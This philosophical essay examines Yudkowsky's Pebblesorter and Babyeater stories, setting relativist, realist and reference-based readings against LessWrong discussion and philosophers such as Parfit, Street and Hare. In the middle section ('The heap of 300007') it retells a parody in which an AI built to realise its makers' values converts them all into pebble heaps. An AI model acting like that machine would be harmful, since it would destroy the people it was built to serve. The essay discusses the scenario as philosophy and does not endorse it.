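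In a related complaint, one critic asked why somebody couldn't end a war between humans and Pebblesorters for control of the galaxy by explaining that humans do what they ought and Pebblesorters do what they p-ought. Both sides would accept the explanation and keep fighting. Yudkowsky's theory does leave humans with a moral question about how to treat the Pebblesorters, and another reader thought it would be wrong to destroy or reprogram them. The Pebblesorters would have to decide how to treat us by their own standard, which might well require turning us into sorters. If the two standards require different settlements, the theory offers no further standard that both sides have reason to accept.

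## The relativist reading: human morality as one more way of sorting pebbles

Many readers conclude that human morality is just our own way of sorting pebbles. On this reading, we care about happy children, Pebblesorters care about prime heaps, and nothing makes either set of values better than the other. Some took this to be the moral of the parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. One reader liked its "subtle reminder that morals and values are relative", and another thought it implied that the relativists were right. Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist, but this reading is more plausible than his denial suggests.

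### What the Heap Relativists get right and wrong

The Heap Relativists make the only good prediction in the parable, that a superintelligence might not want correct heaps. One early commenter sided with their opponents, arguing that a superintelligent machine would easily work out that "correct" meant prime. Another replied that the first commenter had worked this out too, and asked whether they now planned to dedicate their life to pebbles.

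The relativists are wrong about 91, because it is 13 times 7 whether or not anyone finds "13!" persuasive. Their account of history is also poor. If opinion about heaps changed at random, it should sometimes change back, yet no civilisation since the scattering of Biko's heaps has seriously doubted that 91 is incorrect. Wherever the Pebblesorters have come to agree, their judgements match the arithmetic.

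The Heap Relativists would have a better case if there were no pattern to find. In *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a discussion thread from July 2012, one reader wished that Yudkowsky had picked the heap sizes at random, so that spotting the primes would not distract people. Another answered that the pattern was the point, because some computation settles which heaps are correct even though no Pebblesorter knows what it is. If the sizes had been random, Biko could not have been wrong. The parable therefore refutes the Heap Relativists only because Yudkowsky gave the species a hidden rule, and it cannot show whether humans have one.

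The Heap Relativists also promise peace, but it is hard to see how they would deliver it. Philosophy Now's *Are You A Garbled Relativist* examines the view that each culture's moral judgements hold for that culture and outsiders have no standing to criticise them. On that view, a culture that believes it may enslave dark-skinned people can carry on, because the enslaved people's beliefs have no bearing on it. In the Pebblesorters' war, which it took a factorisation to end, relativism would likewise have given Y'ha-nthlei no reason to stop at the border if its standard told it to scatter heaps of 1957 wherever it found them.

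### The verdicts and the system

A cleverer Heap Relativist would concede that 91 is not prime and ask why anyone should want prime heaps. A 2008 comment under the parable, which a reply attributes to Yvain, makes the same distinction. Yvain was the name under which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander first wrote on LessWrong, according to EA Forum's *Scott Alexander*. Yvain wrote that the verdicts of our moral system are no more relative or arbitrary than the statement that some number is prime, but that which system the human race uses is "relative, arbitrary, and meaningless", just as the Pebblesorters had no reason to prefer primes to even numbers or perfect numbers (those equal to the sum of their smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3).

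This is much better than Heap Relativism. It explains how Biko could be wrong and how his descendants could improve on him, without needing a neutral judge. It also keeps Yvain's good prediction that a clever machine could follow our moral system better than we do, but only if somebody gave it that goal. A machine told to do whatever seemed right to it would probably do nothing or fail spectacularly.

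One reader objected that human morality is arbitrary only in the sense that it is "arbitrary" to prefer life to death, since people mostly condemn what is likely to harm others. One reply cited Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who argues that many people also condemn disloyalty and impurity where nobody gets hurt. Another granted that avoiding harm is not at all arbitrary given what humans prefer, but said that objectively it is on a par with making paperclips. The objector had already struggled to say which others count. They could find nothing wrong with either the view that a pig is a machine for turning corn into meat or the view that a pig is our moral equal, and did not think either side could convince the other even in principle.

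Still, "arbitrary" is a misleading word for what Yvain had in mind, because it suggests that somebody chose the standard on a whim. No Pebblesorter ever chose between primes and even numbers, and a creature that cared about nothing would have no way of choosing. "Contingent" would be more accurate, since a different history would have produced a different standard. "Meaningless" is even more misleading than "arbitrary", because the heaps mean a great deal to the Pebblesorters.

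Without those two words, the remaining claim is that no argument from outside both standards favours either of them. Yudkowsky accepts this, which is why a commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* called him "technically not a moral relativist" but thought his beliefs were in practice closer to those of a naive philosophy student who professes relativism than to those of one who rejects it.

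### Right by which standard?

The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "should". Several commenters treat it as a two-place predicate, a term that needs two things filled in before a sentence using it can be true or false. "Taller" is an example, because a person can only be taller than someone or something else. On this reading, "the Pebblesorters should split that heap of 38" is incomplete until the speaker adds a standard. It is true by the Pebblesorters' standard and false by ours.

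The subject came up when a reader joked about a Pebblesorter sage who taught that every heap scatters in the end, and that the path to enlightenment was to build none. The other Pebblesorters killed him. Yudkowsky replied that they `Pebblesorter::should` have. This startled TheOtherDave, a commenter who favours the two-place reading, because Yudkowsky normally refused to use "should" for alien values. Yudkowsky said the joke needed it, and repeated that names in different namespaces have nothing to do with each other. Someone else found this a dubious way to justify a use of English, arguing that nobody would give two functions the same name unless they saw a connection between them.

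Ordinary speakers rarely state a standard. One commenter suggested that they leave it out and expect the listener to fill in the speaker's own, much as "it's raining" leaves out the place. TheOtherDave doubted that people do this consistently. If you tell someone that an act is right, you can't count on them to supply the standard you had in mind. That hardly matters if you only want to show which side you're on, but it matters if you want to communicate anything more detailed.

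A speaker in a PBS Wisconsin lecture argues that relativism is incoherent and that the real choice is between absolutism and nihilism. The two-place reading shows why someone might think so. Take murdermax, a standard invented by one commenter, which scores the world by how many people get murdered. Anyone can agree that murdermax recommends murder without wanting to commit one. So once the standard is spelled out, a moral claim only describes what that standard recommends and leaves open what to do. If the relativist adds that we should follow our own standard, that "should" needs a standard too.

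The relativist's best answer is that people use their standard without describing it, just as someone who shouts "come here" doesn't have to name the place. This view is very close to Yudkowsky's, and the two lead to the same verdicts for people as they are now. They differ over the murder pill. If the unspoken standard is always the speaker's own, then people who have taken the pill speak truly when they call murder right. On Yudkowsky's view, those people now mean something else by "right".

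Yvain objected that this last move could be used to rule out relativism about anything. Suppose a spaceship leaves Earth at 98 per cent of the speed of light. When five years have passed on Earth, only about one has passed on board, since √(1 − 0.98²) is roughly 0.2. Physicists say that each figure is correct relative to its own frame of reference. By the same move, we could define "time" as time on Earth, where most people live. A traveller who said "one year" would then be wrong, or would mean one "s-year", and we could conclude that time is not relative.

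Reserving a word for our own standard cannot refute relativism, since nobody would accept the same move as a refutation of Einstein. But the comparison doesn't establish relativism either. The two clocks measure the same kind of thing, and physics supplies a formula for converting one reading into the other. No formula converts the primality of a heap into the rightness of an act. The clocks are a good model for morality only if humans and Pebblesorters are measuring one thing from two positions, which Yudkowsky denies.

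### The heap of 300007

The sharpest version of the relativist reading is a reader's comment under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* that continues the parable and has a Pebblesorter argue Yudkowsky's side.

A brilliant young AI researcher realises that the Pebblesorters could analyse the common core of their ethical judgements and build a machine to carry out the computation behind them. Such a machine would do what Pebblesorters want, so they could trust it to put the world in order. A traditionalist sees no need for it, because the Great Book already records every ethical argument about problems up to 1957. The researcher replies that the Great Book is only a lookup table, a list of stored answers, whereas the algorithm could handle new questions such as 300007 and still be provably correct. (300007 is prime. To prove it by hand, a Pebblesorter would have to try all 101 primes up to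 547.)

A Heap Relativist then asks how anyone knows that this is the right thing to do, and why what Pebblesorters want should be privileged. The researcher calls this a wrong question because it presumes "some kind of magical Sorter in the sky". Even if there were such a Sorter, the researcher argues, Pebblesorters would have no reason to accept its heaps unless their own computation approved of them. The researcher says "right" just means that computation, and sees nothing else it could mean. The Relativist then imagines an alien race called humans, who would be as happy with nine pebbles as with seven. The researcher agrees that they would, but thinks this doesn't matter because humans "aren't right".

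Soon afterwards, the researcher discovers Factorial Decision Theory and uses it to work out what Pebblesorters ultimately want, which is surprisingly simple. The researcher builds the machine, and it starts bringing everything within its reach to an ethically optimal state. The Heap Relativist happens to be the last survivor. As the machine begins turning its body into a heap of 300007 pebbles, it looks around at the optimised remains of its species and is enlightened.

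The researcher gives Yudkowsky's own replies, with a Sorter in the sky in place of the Stone Tablet. Yudkowsky had already granted that a Pebblesorter could make his speech, but here the speech leads to the death of everyone who accepted it. Nothing goes wrong by the Pebblesorters' own standards, because the machine makes no mistake and the heap is prime. If these replies would reassure a Pebblesorter who is about to be turned into pebbles, a human might wonder how much reassurance to take from them.

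A defender of the fixed-computation view can accept nearly all of this. "They aren't right" sounds monstrous only because it uses our word "right". If we replace that word with "p-right", the sentence is true and harmless. The ending horrifies us because we judge it wrong by our own standard, and the defender never claimed that doing what is p-right would be good for anybody.

Another reader pointed out that humans value humans, among other things, while Pebblesorters value only things that are not Pebblesorters. A machine that faithfully carried out the Pebblesorters' standard would have no reason to keep them alive once it could sort without them, but a machine that carried out ours would have many reasons to keep us alive. This makes the human case less alarming, though it depends on what our standard implies when worked out in full. One commenter was sure that a machine with the commenter's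 own values would kill them, because the same matter could be rearranged to produce more of what they valued.

The parody is compatible with the claim that "right" refers to something definite, but it undermines the idea that knowing this should make anyone feel safe. One reader worried that a machine extrapolating the Pebblesorters' wishes would go on sorting pebbles, which seemed like a malfunction. Another reader was amused by the worry, having assumed that continued sorting would mean the machine was working well.

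### Babyeaters among us

Some readers have applied the story to disagreements between humans. After finishing the novella, one asked on LessWrong whether many dealings between humans are really dealings between humans and Babyeaters. The reader suggested that a religious person and an atheist arguing about God look like Babyeaters to each other, as do the audiences of Fox News and CNN. This felt to the reader like a kind of ethical nihilism, and they asked whether philosophers had a name for it.

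The main answer described an ethics as a ranking of all possible outcomes from best to worst, which you follow by choosing the highest-ranked outcome you can bring about. Three possible outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and humans, Babyeaters and Superhappies each follow a different ranking. The answerer thought nihilism was a mistake, since if we call one of the rankings "moral", it is an objective fact that the others are not that ranking. Someone then asked whether, in calling a ranking "moral", we recognise something about it or merely stipulate a name for it. Yvain's clocks raise the same question.

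Orderings also help to test the comparison with the news audiences. Ten outcomes can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so two people who rank them will very likely differ somewhere. But ten outcomes make only 45 pairs, and if the two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring outcomes, the two people agree about the other 44 pairs. If one ranking reverses the other, they agree about none. The two people have "different ethics" in the answerer's sense in both cases, but only the second case looks much like a meeting of species. Another reader attributed the comparison to a lack of imagination about how different aliens could be.

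Many human quarrels also depend on facts. An atheist and a believer disagree about whether God exists, and either would revise many moral opinions if they changed their mind about that. The Babyeaters, by contrast, already know what happens to the children. People can also have different priorities without having different standards. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* imagined Bob, a family man, and Sally, a dedicated athlete. They can agree that Bob should go to his sister's concert tonight and that Sally should train.

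But there is a better argument for the extension than the one about television. A commenter under the parable objected that Pebblesorters all share a hidden rule, so their disagreements would vanish if they were better at arithmetic, whereas humans share no such rule, "not waiting to emerge, just not". If that is correct, some human disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. The dispute about pigs is plausibly one of these, since two people could know everything about a pig's mind and still differ over how much it counts.

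Another LessWrong commenter used the Pebblesorters to argue the opposite about a human case. In the commenter's story, most Pebblesorters like heaps of 13 best and a few like heaps of 11. The majority wrongly believes that 11 is not prime, so it persecutes the minority and threatens them with a hell where they will make heaps of 8 and 9 forever. Larry, who secretly prefers 11, is ashamed of himself, but he has no need to be, because 11 *is* prime. Larry stands for a gay man whose devout parents, in the commenter's view, are mistaken about what morality permits. A reader replied that the parents would tell the same story with 9 in place of 11. Anyone can settle the dispute about pebbles by division, but in the human dispute each side thinks it has already worked out the answer.

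So the aliens can illustrate a human quarrel either as a mistake within a shared standard or as a clash between two standards, but neither the illustration nor the fact that each side finds the other monstrous shows which it is. Y'ha-nthlei and Y'not'ha-nthlei had the same standard, yet they used nuclear weapons on each other over heaps of 1957.

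## The realist reading: the aliens are mistaken, or are not valuing anything we can understand

Moral realists think that some argument independent of both human and Pebblesorter standards favours ours, while Yudkowsky and the relativists think there is no such argument. The philosophers who supplied the best candidates mostly wrote decades before the stories and used smaller examples: a saucer of mud, an urge to turn on radios, a man who doesn't mind agony if it falls on a Tuesday. Some of these examples support the claim that sorting pebbles is not intelligible as a value. Others suggest that every being has a reason to prevent agony, whatever that being cares about. LessWrong readers have also argued about a third claim, that an intelligent Pebblesorter would realise its values were mistaken and drop them.

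### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud and, when we ask what for, says they just want it. Anscombe thought we could make no sense of this. In her view, to want something is to see it as good in some way. The person may be wrong that the mud has the feature they see in it, but that feature "must really be one of the many forms of good" (quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable*, 2009). Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, takes her to claim that if we keep asking why someone wants a thing, we must eventually get an answer that shows what is desirable about it, after which there is no point in asking again.

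If we keep asking a Pebblesorter for reasons, we also reach a final answer, but it doesn't satisfy a human. Biko made a heap of 91 because he thought it was correct. If we ask why anyone should make correct heaps, no Pebblesorter has an answer or feels the need for one. Learning that "correct" means "prime" helps us predict the next heap, but not understand why anyone would start a nuclear war over 1957 pebbles.

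Philippa Foot similarly argued in *Moral Beliefs* (1958), against philosophers who thought otherwise, that a person can't call just anything good without misusing the word. Nobody could think a man good merely because he clasps and unclasps his hands, or because he never turns north-north-east after turning south-south-west, without some background that connected these habits with benefit or harm. She thought pride was limited in the same way. A man can't be proud of the sky unless he believes it is somehow his own achievement, for example because he saved it from falling. If Foot is right, the Pebblesorters' "correct" is not a moral word, because a heap of 23 pebbles does nobody any good. Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, but Foot's also counts against describing sorting as the Pebblesorters' *morality*.

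Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993) describes a man who turns on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he doesn't care whether the radio is tuned to a station. He is simply disposed to turn radios on. Quinn thinks this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, because he sees nothing worthwhile in doing so. On this view, the Pebblesorters are like this man, and their disposition to sort pebbles gives them no reason to sort them, even if the whole planet shares it.

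John Rawls was more tolerant. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls admits that we would be surprised to meet him and would look for some other explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man really is like this and can't change, Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for him and that a rational plan for his life would center on it.

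The grass-counter enjoys counting, while the radio man gets nothing out of turning on radios. The Pebblesorters seem closer to the grass-counter, since they sort with passion and were sorry to lose the most beautiful heaps of 91. But they would reject Rawls's description of their good, because they don't sort for pleasure, any more than most parents look after their children for pleasure.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) accepts the principle behind the mud and the radios, that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. But he has trouble finding real people who do, because most crazy desires turn out to have something to be said for them. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who likes the idea of parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit calls this an excellent whim. If parsley on the moon is appealing enough that wanting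 it isn't irrational, so is a prime heap, which nobody can divide into equal smaller heaps. Humans have admired prime numbers for more than two thousand years, but we can't easily understand why primes should matter more than everything else.

### What we fail to understand

The philosopher James Lenman thinks the mud example proves even less than this. In *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* (2005), he points out that when someone says they want a thing, we have to work out what they want to do with it. Someone who says they want a fish wants to eat one if they are in a restaurant and to catch one if they are on a riverbank. We work this out from our knowledge of what humans usually want, but that knowledge doesn't help with a saucer of mud. If the person says they want somebody to put a saucer of mud in their hands, however, we can tell that they are weird because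 we know exactly what they want.

"I don't understand what you want" can mean that I can't tell what would satisfy you, or that I can't see why you would want it. A passenger who asks for the most uncomfortable seat on a plane baffles us only in the second sense, since we know which seat to give them. In the first sense, the Pebblesorters are unusually intelligible, because a human who knows about primes can say what they want more precisely than the Pebblesorters can.

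Lenman also thinks Quinn made his case too easy by examining a single urge. Human desires form large, stable patterns. Someone turns on a radio because they like the music, expect to regret a joyless life and don't want others to find them dull. Lenman suspects that reasons are what such a pattern looks like from the inside. He imagines a creature that only wants to keep eating plankton, and doubts that it would ever form the idea of a reason. The Pebblesorters have one ultimate aim, yet they have philosophers, politics and second thoughts about their ancestors, and they can be talked out of a war. If Lenman is right about the plankton-eater, the realist might ask whether a species with so narrow an aim could have developed such a culture, but the parable is too short to answer this.

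The Babyeaters raise much less of a problem for Anscombe. They can describe eating their children as loyalty to the tribe or a sacrifice for the common good, and humans recognise both as forms of good. Foot's later work makes them even harder to fault. According to Lenman, she argued that some goodness plainly doesn't depend on what anyone wants, as when we say that a tree has good roots. Judith Jarvis Thomson's example is kudzu, an invasive vine. Nobody sensible wants a healthy kudzu vine, but it is clearly in better condition than a stunted one. If we judge living things by what their kind needs, an ancestral Babyeater who joined in the cull seems a good specimen, because its tribe raised more healthy young that way.

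### Could a Pebblesorter think its way out?

In a 2013 LessWrong exchange, one commenter argued that rational Pebblesorters who could find no reason for sorting would recognise it as silly, just as humans may collect stamps for years and then decide it was pointless. Another commenter also found the Pebblesorters' values arbitrary, but replied that they only look that way from outside. A Pebblesorter's justifications start from sorting, so it would never notice that sorting itself lacked one.

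The first commenter answered that rational agents can examine their own thinking. He or she argued that evolution builds minds messily, so most of them will be able to revise their values and will eventually converge on one ethical system through their shared rationality. The sceptic asked how anyone could know this about "most" minds, since evolution built humans messily too and it is not obvious that humans can revise their deepest goals. The first commenter said that people plainly have different goals at 5, 20 and 60. A third participant asked for a source and suggested that people only find new ways of pursuing the same goals. The reply was to ask how many five-year-olds have the goal of sitting down with a nice cup of tea. This didn't settle the question, because an adult might want the tea for the same comfort a child gets from a blanket.

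The stamps are a better example than the tea, but they don't prove much either. A collector usually gives up stamps because something else matters more, such as company or money. A Pebblesorter could decide that heaps were pointless only by comparing them with something it cared about independently of heaps, and Yudkowsky gave it nothing like that.

Parfit, though a realist himself, saw the general difficulty for theorists who say that a crazy desire would never survive clear thinking about the facts. If they define "clear thinking" to exclude the desire, they have assumed what they wanted to prove. If they are predicting what clear thinkers would want, nobody knows whether the prediction is true. He concluded that anyone who thinks some desires are irrational should say so directly and explain why, instead of hoping that thinking will remove them. So the claim that a rational Pebblesorter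 would stop needs a separate argument about what is wrong with sorting.

It is also unclear whether making their principles more systematic would bring the Pebblesorters closer to our values. Carlsmith compares much of moral philosophy to fitting a curve, in which people look for simple principles that match their judgements about cases and then revise the judgements that don't fit. He thinks realists have an obvious reason to do this, since they hope to discover a truth, but that it is less clear why anyone else should. Without a truth to aim at, the process might end anywhere, even in the principle "maximize bricks!" Human judgements often conflict. Many people believe that they must ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning nearby, that they may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no important difference between the two cases. They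 have to give up one of these beliefs. A Pebblesorter who discovered the rule about primes would find that it matched every settled judgement in the history of the species and required rejecting only a few old mistakes like Biko's, so it would have more reason than we do to think it had discovered the truth.

In February 2026 another reader raised a different doubt in *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*, asking whether a feeling creature could have a fixed ultimate goal. A knife is good if you want a knife but bad if you want a cup. Since what people want changes all the time, the reader suggested that the only thing we value permanently is wanting or valuing itself. It would then be strange for a sentient being to want correct heaps forever. The few replies were mostly about how confusingly the question was put.

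The worry that sentient beings could not have a constant aim has some force against a caricature of the Pebblesorters, but in the parable their verdict on heaps of 91 pebbles changes while the hidden test stays the same. Similarly, someone can want a knife at lunch and a cup at tea because they are hungry first and thirsty later. Many animals seem to dislike being burnt at every stage of their lives, so it is hard to see why sentience would rule out a constant aim.

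### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit's most famous example is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares equally about the quality of his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday comes, he minds what happens to him as much as anyone would. But before then, he would choose a very painful operation on the Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday. He knows how much each would hurt, and he agrees that he is the one who would suffer and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar.

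David Hume claimed that no desire is contrary to reason unless it rests on a false belief. Parfit imagines a man who has no false beliefs but prefers the worse of two pains because it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Parfit also describes a man who cares greatly about everybody within a mile of his house and hardly at all about people a quarter of a mile beyond that. Both men draw an arbitrary line between equally bad sufferings.

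In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit used this to attack theories that base all reasons on desires. Edward (2022) sets out the argument in *St. Petersburg covers, the agony argument, and Notes from Underground*. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. If reasons came only from desires, a person with no desire that the agony would frustrate would have no such reason. So reasons do not come only from desires. Edward thinks Russian literature suggests a reply, and the title refers to Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator insists that a person may want what hurts him. Parfit can allow for that, since a reason against agony need not be conclusive, and someone might still accept the agony as a penance or to become tougher.

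The argument doesn't apply to the parable as long as the Pebblesorters only make heaps, because heaps feel nothing when they are scattered. People suffer in the wars, but the Pebblesorters could make correct heaps without fighting. In the novella, by contrast, the Babyeaters' central duty consists of inflicting suffering. The children scream and protest, so some Babyeaters object to the practice without a human philosopher telling them it is bad.

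To show that the adult Babyeaters are mistaken, the realist has to argue from the badness of one's own agony to the badness of someone else's. Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984) supplies part of this argument. Parfit asks how someone who believes in pure self-interest could criticise a man who cares less about pain that is further in the future. The obvious criticism is that a later pain hurts just as much when it comes. But somebody else's pain also hurts just as much, so an egoist who makes this criticism is open to it too. The Babyeater children's agony likewise hurts no less because they are children or because they are going to die.

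But Parfit uses the comparison to challenge the egoist and does not claim that it proves egoism irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* he concedes that having no concern for other people, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". The Babyeaters do have concern for others, because they love their children. So a realist who says that they are wrong, and that they could in principle see it, needs to show more than that they ignore some pain.

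### Street's Indy

Sharon Street, an American philosopher known for an evolutionary argument against moral realism, thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent already values. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she responded to realists' imaginary examples of people who have bizarre values but make no mistake of logic or fact. She calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. Besides the man who is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays, the best known is an ideal Caligula who wants to torture people and has thought it through. Street replies that such people seem irrational because philosophers describe them in only a sentence or two, and we imagine the rest of them as ordinary humans, who would have to be confused to have these values. If we imagine an eccentric's whole psychology in detail, she argues, we find something more like an alien.

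Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (5 February 2009) describes and criticises Street's treatment of the Tuesday man. In one of the two versions Street considers, the man's preferences change at midnight. During the rest of the week he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer in order to spare himself later, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement, so he resembles two people fighting over one body more than one irrational person.

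In the other version, the man doesn't mind the pain even when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy, and supposes that a strange evolutionary history made him detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a trained monk might be from the heat of burning coals. He notices the pain but remains calm, so it seems rather sensible for him to book his operation for a Tuesday.

Chappell thinks Indy seems sensible because Street has given him a different attitude from the one Parfit described. Indy could sit in a dungeon without a calendar, notice that pain had stopped bothering him and conclude that it must be Tuesday. He is responding to a difference in how his pain feels, and he has no special attitude to Tuesdays as such. To test this, Chappell has him choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, both inflicted by a machine. On Tuesday the machine will remove his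 usual detachment, even if that means persuading him it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he never had Future-Tuesday-Indifference, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he looks just as irrational as Parfit said.

This is a good objection to Indy, but other eccentrics might still look sane once we remove such complications. Parfit himself describes a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his position would hope for the ten hours yesterday, although that would mean nine more hours of agony, and few think this preference irrational. A species that felt the same about past and future pain might find us nearly as odd as we find the Tuesday man.

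### A Pebblesorter in full

Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters are not ideally coherent, since they make mistakes in arithmetic and don't know their own rule. To use Street's method, we have to imagine an improved Pebblesorter that can factorise any number and knows that the correct heaps are the prime ones. It also knows that its ancestors began sorting because of an accident of sexual selection and that no other species cares about the heaps, but it still sorts them every day.

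It is hard to find a mistake in this. The Tuesday man prefers what he agrees is the worse of two pains, and so goes against something he cares about on every other day. The Pebblesorter goes against nothing it cares about. Its rule doesn't draw an arbitrary line between similar cases either, because a prime heap differs from a composite one in a definite way. (If simplicity were a test of good values, the Pebblesorter would do better than we do.)

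Chappell's machine shows another difference from Indy. If we offered the ideal Pebblesorter a drug that would make a heap of 91 feel correct, it would refuse, just as its ancestors scattered Biko's gemstones despite their beauty. It wants the heap to *be* correct, so we can't explain its behaviour as an ordinary taste for pleasant feelings in an unusual body.

A realist can still suspect that the description includes something human. When we picture the Pebblesorter as patient, curious and devoted to elegant numbers, we may be picturing a mathematician, and we already think mathematics is worth doing. Without the elegance and the devotion, the Pebblesorter is as hard to understand as the man and his radios. Street can fairly reply that removing everything we can sympathise with leaves a creature we can't sympathise with, but doesn't show that the creature is mistaken.

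### A Babyeater and its child

Yudkowsky had already described the Babyeaters in the way Street recommends, including their evolutionary history and vocabulary. By the end of the first chapter, they are horrible but not obviously confused.

But Street's defense of Indy doesn't carry over to the Babyeaters. She made Tuesday pain look less terrible by describing someone who doesn't suffer from it in the normal way. A Babyeater child does suffer, and a fuller description of the family only makes this clearer. Her method also asks us to take up the eccentric's point of view, which here would leave out the points of view of hundreds of children.

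A realist could separate what is morally right from what an agent has reason to do. According to Angra Mainyu, a reader commenting under exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), Street suggests something similar about the ideal Caligula when she says we should set aside our feeling that "moral reasons" must apply to him and ask what reasons he has overall. The reader found it implausible that the goodness of Caligula, or of aliens who hunt humans for sport, could depend on anyone's attitudes. The reader thought that if Street is right about reasons, the best remaining option is that moral truths hold for everyone but do not give everyone a reason to act, so Caligula would be evil but have no reason to stop.

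exapologist was happy to relate reasons to a species. Selection gave us certain basic judgements, these give every human real reasons, and the only answer to "why these judgements?" is that we are made that way. This fits the Babyeaters neatly, but it gives a realist like Parfit much less than he wants. It means that humans have reasons to save the children, while the adults may have none to spare them.

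So the realist has to insist that the child's agony gives the adult, too, a reason not to hurt it. The novella supports this claim more than it first appears to, because Babyeater parents admire the sacrifice precisely because it is hard for them. They see a reason not to hurt a screaming child, but they think honour and loyalty to the tribe outweigh that reason.

Parfit's argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that agony counts against an act, which most Babyeaters might well admit. It doesn't settle how much agony counts, or whether sacrifice counts for anything. The realist can point out that Babyeaters now have the technology to bear one child at a time, so the sacrifice no longer feeds anyone. But humans also keep values that have outlived their original use. Couples who use contraception still care about fidelity, and they would reject an alien's claim that the pill had made it pointless.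 To show that the Babyeaters are mistaken, the realist needs a way of weighing the sacrifice against the child's agony that doesn't simply repeat human intuitions about the two.

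## Whether humans and Babyeaters disagree: tests of moral reference

A human and a Babyeater could agree on every fact about an eaten child, including its age, how long it took to die and which adult ate it. The Babyeater would still call the deed "good", and the human would still deny that it was. Yudkowsky, the realist and the relativist disagree here about moral reference, which is what a moral word such as "good" picks out when a given speaker uses it.

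### One exchange under three accounts

Suppose an adult Babyeater ate a child in an ordinary cull, as custom requires. A Babyeater says "It was good" in its own language, and a human answers "It was not good" in English.

On Yudkowsky's fixed-content account, each species' word refers to that species' own standard. The act meets the Babyeaters' standard and fails ours, so both remarks are true.

On the practical-role account, a word means "good" if speakers use it to praise things and to decide what to do. The Babyeaters have a word they use that way, so it means "good" even though they apply it to eating babies. A human who condemns eating babies and a Babyeater who praises it are therefore giving opposite answers to the same question. A realist can add that the question has a true answer, so exactly one of them is right. An expressivist thinks moral words express attitudes rather than describe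 facts, so the two remarks conflict as the commands "Eat it" and "Don't eat it" do.

On the speaker-relative account, "good" works like "here". Everybody uses "here" by the same rule, but it refers to Paris for a speaker in Paris and Lima for a speaker in Lima. Similarly, "good" always means "favoured by the speaker's standard", and the standard changes with the speaker.

| Account | Babyeater: "It was good" | Human: "It was not good" | Do they contradict each other? |
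|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed content | True | True | No |
| Practical role, for a realist who thinks the child's agony decides the matter | False | True | Yes |
| Practical role, for an expressivist | Praises the deed, and describes nothing | Refuses the praise, and describes nothing | Yes, as opposite commands do |
| Speaker-relative content | True | True | No |

The fixed-content and speaker-relative accounts give the same verdicts here, but different ones if the Babyeater learns English. On the fixed-content account, the English word "good" refers to the human standard no matter who is speaking, so a Babyeater who says in English that the deed was good says something false and contradicts the human. On the speaker-relative account, the Babyeater says something true, just as a visitor to Lima is right to call Lima "here". The accounts also differ over translation. If both species use their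 words by the same rule, as the speaker-relative account holds, then "good" is a fine translation of the Babyeaters' word. Yudkowsky, however, blames the translation programs for using it.

Some philosophers have accepted that people with different values never contradict each other. One was the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, whom Plunkett and Sundell (2013) discuss in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. On subjectivism, the view that a moral remark reports what the speaker approves of, if one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, both can be telling the truth. Ayer himself held an early kind of expressivism, on which the two men voice feelings and state nothing true or false, but he also denied that a clash of feelings amounted to a dispute. He maintained that "one really never does dispute about questions of value", though he admitted that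 this sounds paradoxical. Most philosophers have found it hard to believe, and two famous thought experiments show why.

### The missionary and the cannibals

R. M. Hare, another British philosopher, published the older of the two in *The Language of Morals* (1952). In it, a missionary arrives on an island inhabited by cannibals, who have a word that they use as he uses "good", to commend people and actions. When he uses their word, they understand that he is commending somebody, but they are surprised that he commends the meek and gentle, because they commend people who are "bold and burly and collect more scalps than average". Plunkett and Sundell, who quote the passage, say they don't endorse its stereotypes of native peoples.

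Hare then considers a theory on which a word's meaning depends on what its speakers apply it to. The missionary's "good" would then mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the cannibals' "good" would mean "productive of maximum scalps". If the missionary said that people who took no scalps were good and the cannibals said that people who took many were good, the two sides would not be disagreeing. But they obviously are disagreeing, so Hare concludes that they mean the same thing by "good". Both use the word to commend, and he takes this to be its meaning.

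A human visiting the Babyeaters would be in much the same position. The Babyeaters would notice that the visitor admires parents who spare their children and find this bizarre, particularly since their symbol for "wrong" also means "mercy". The novella gives Hare some support. The Babyeaters write two megabytes of argument to persuade humanity to eat its young, and in their fiction, aliens who don't eat their young are monsters. They don't treat the human practice as a separate activity with its own rules. This isn't proof, though, because someone can argue with you just to get you to do something, without supposing that you are both talking about the same thing.

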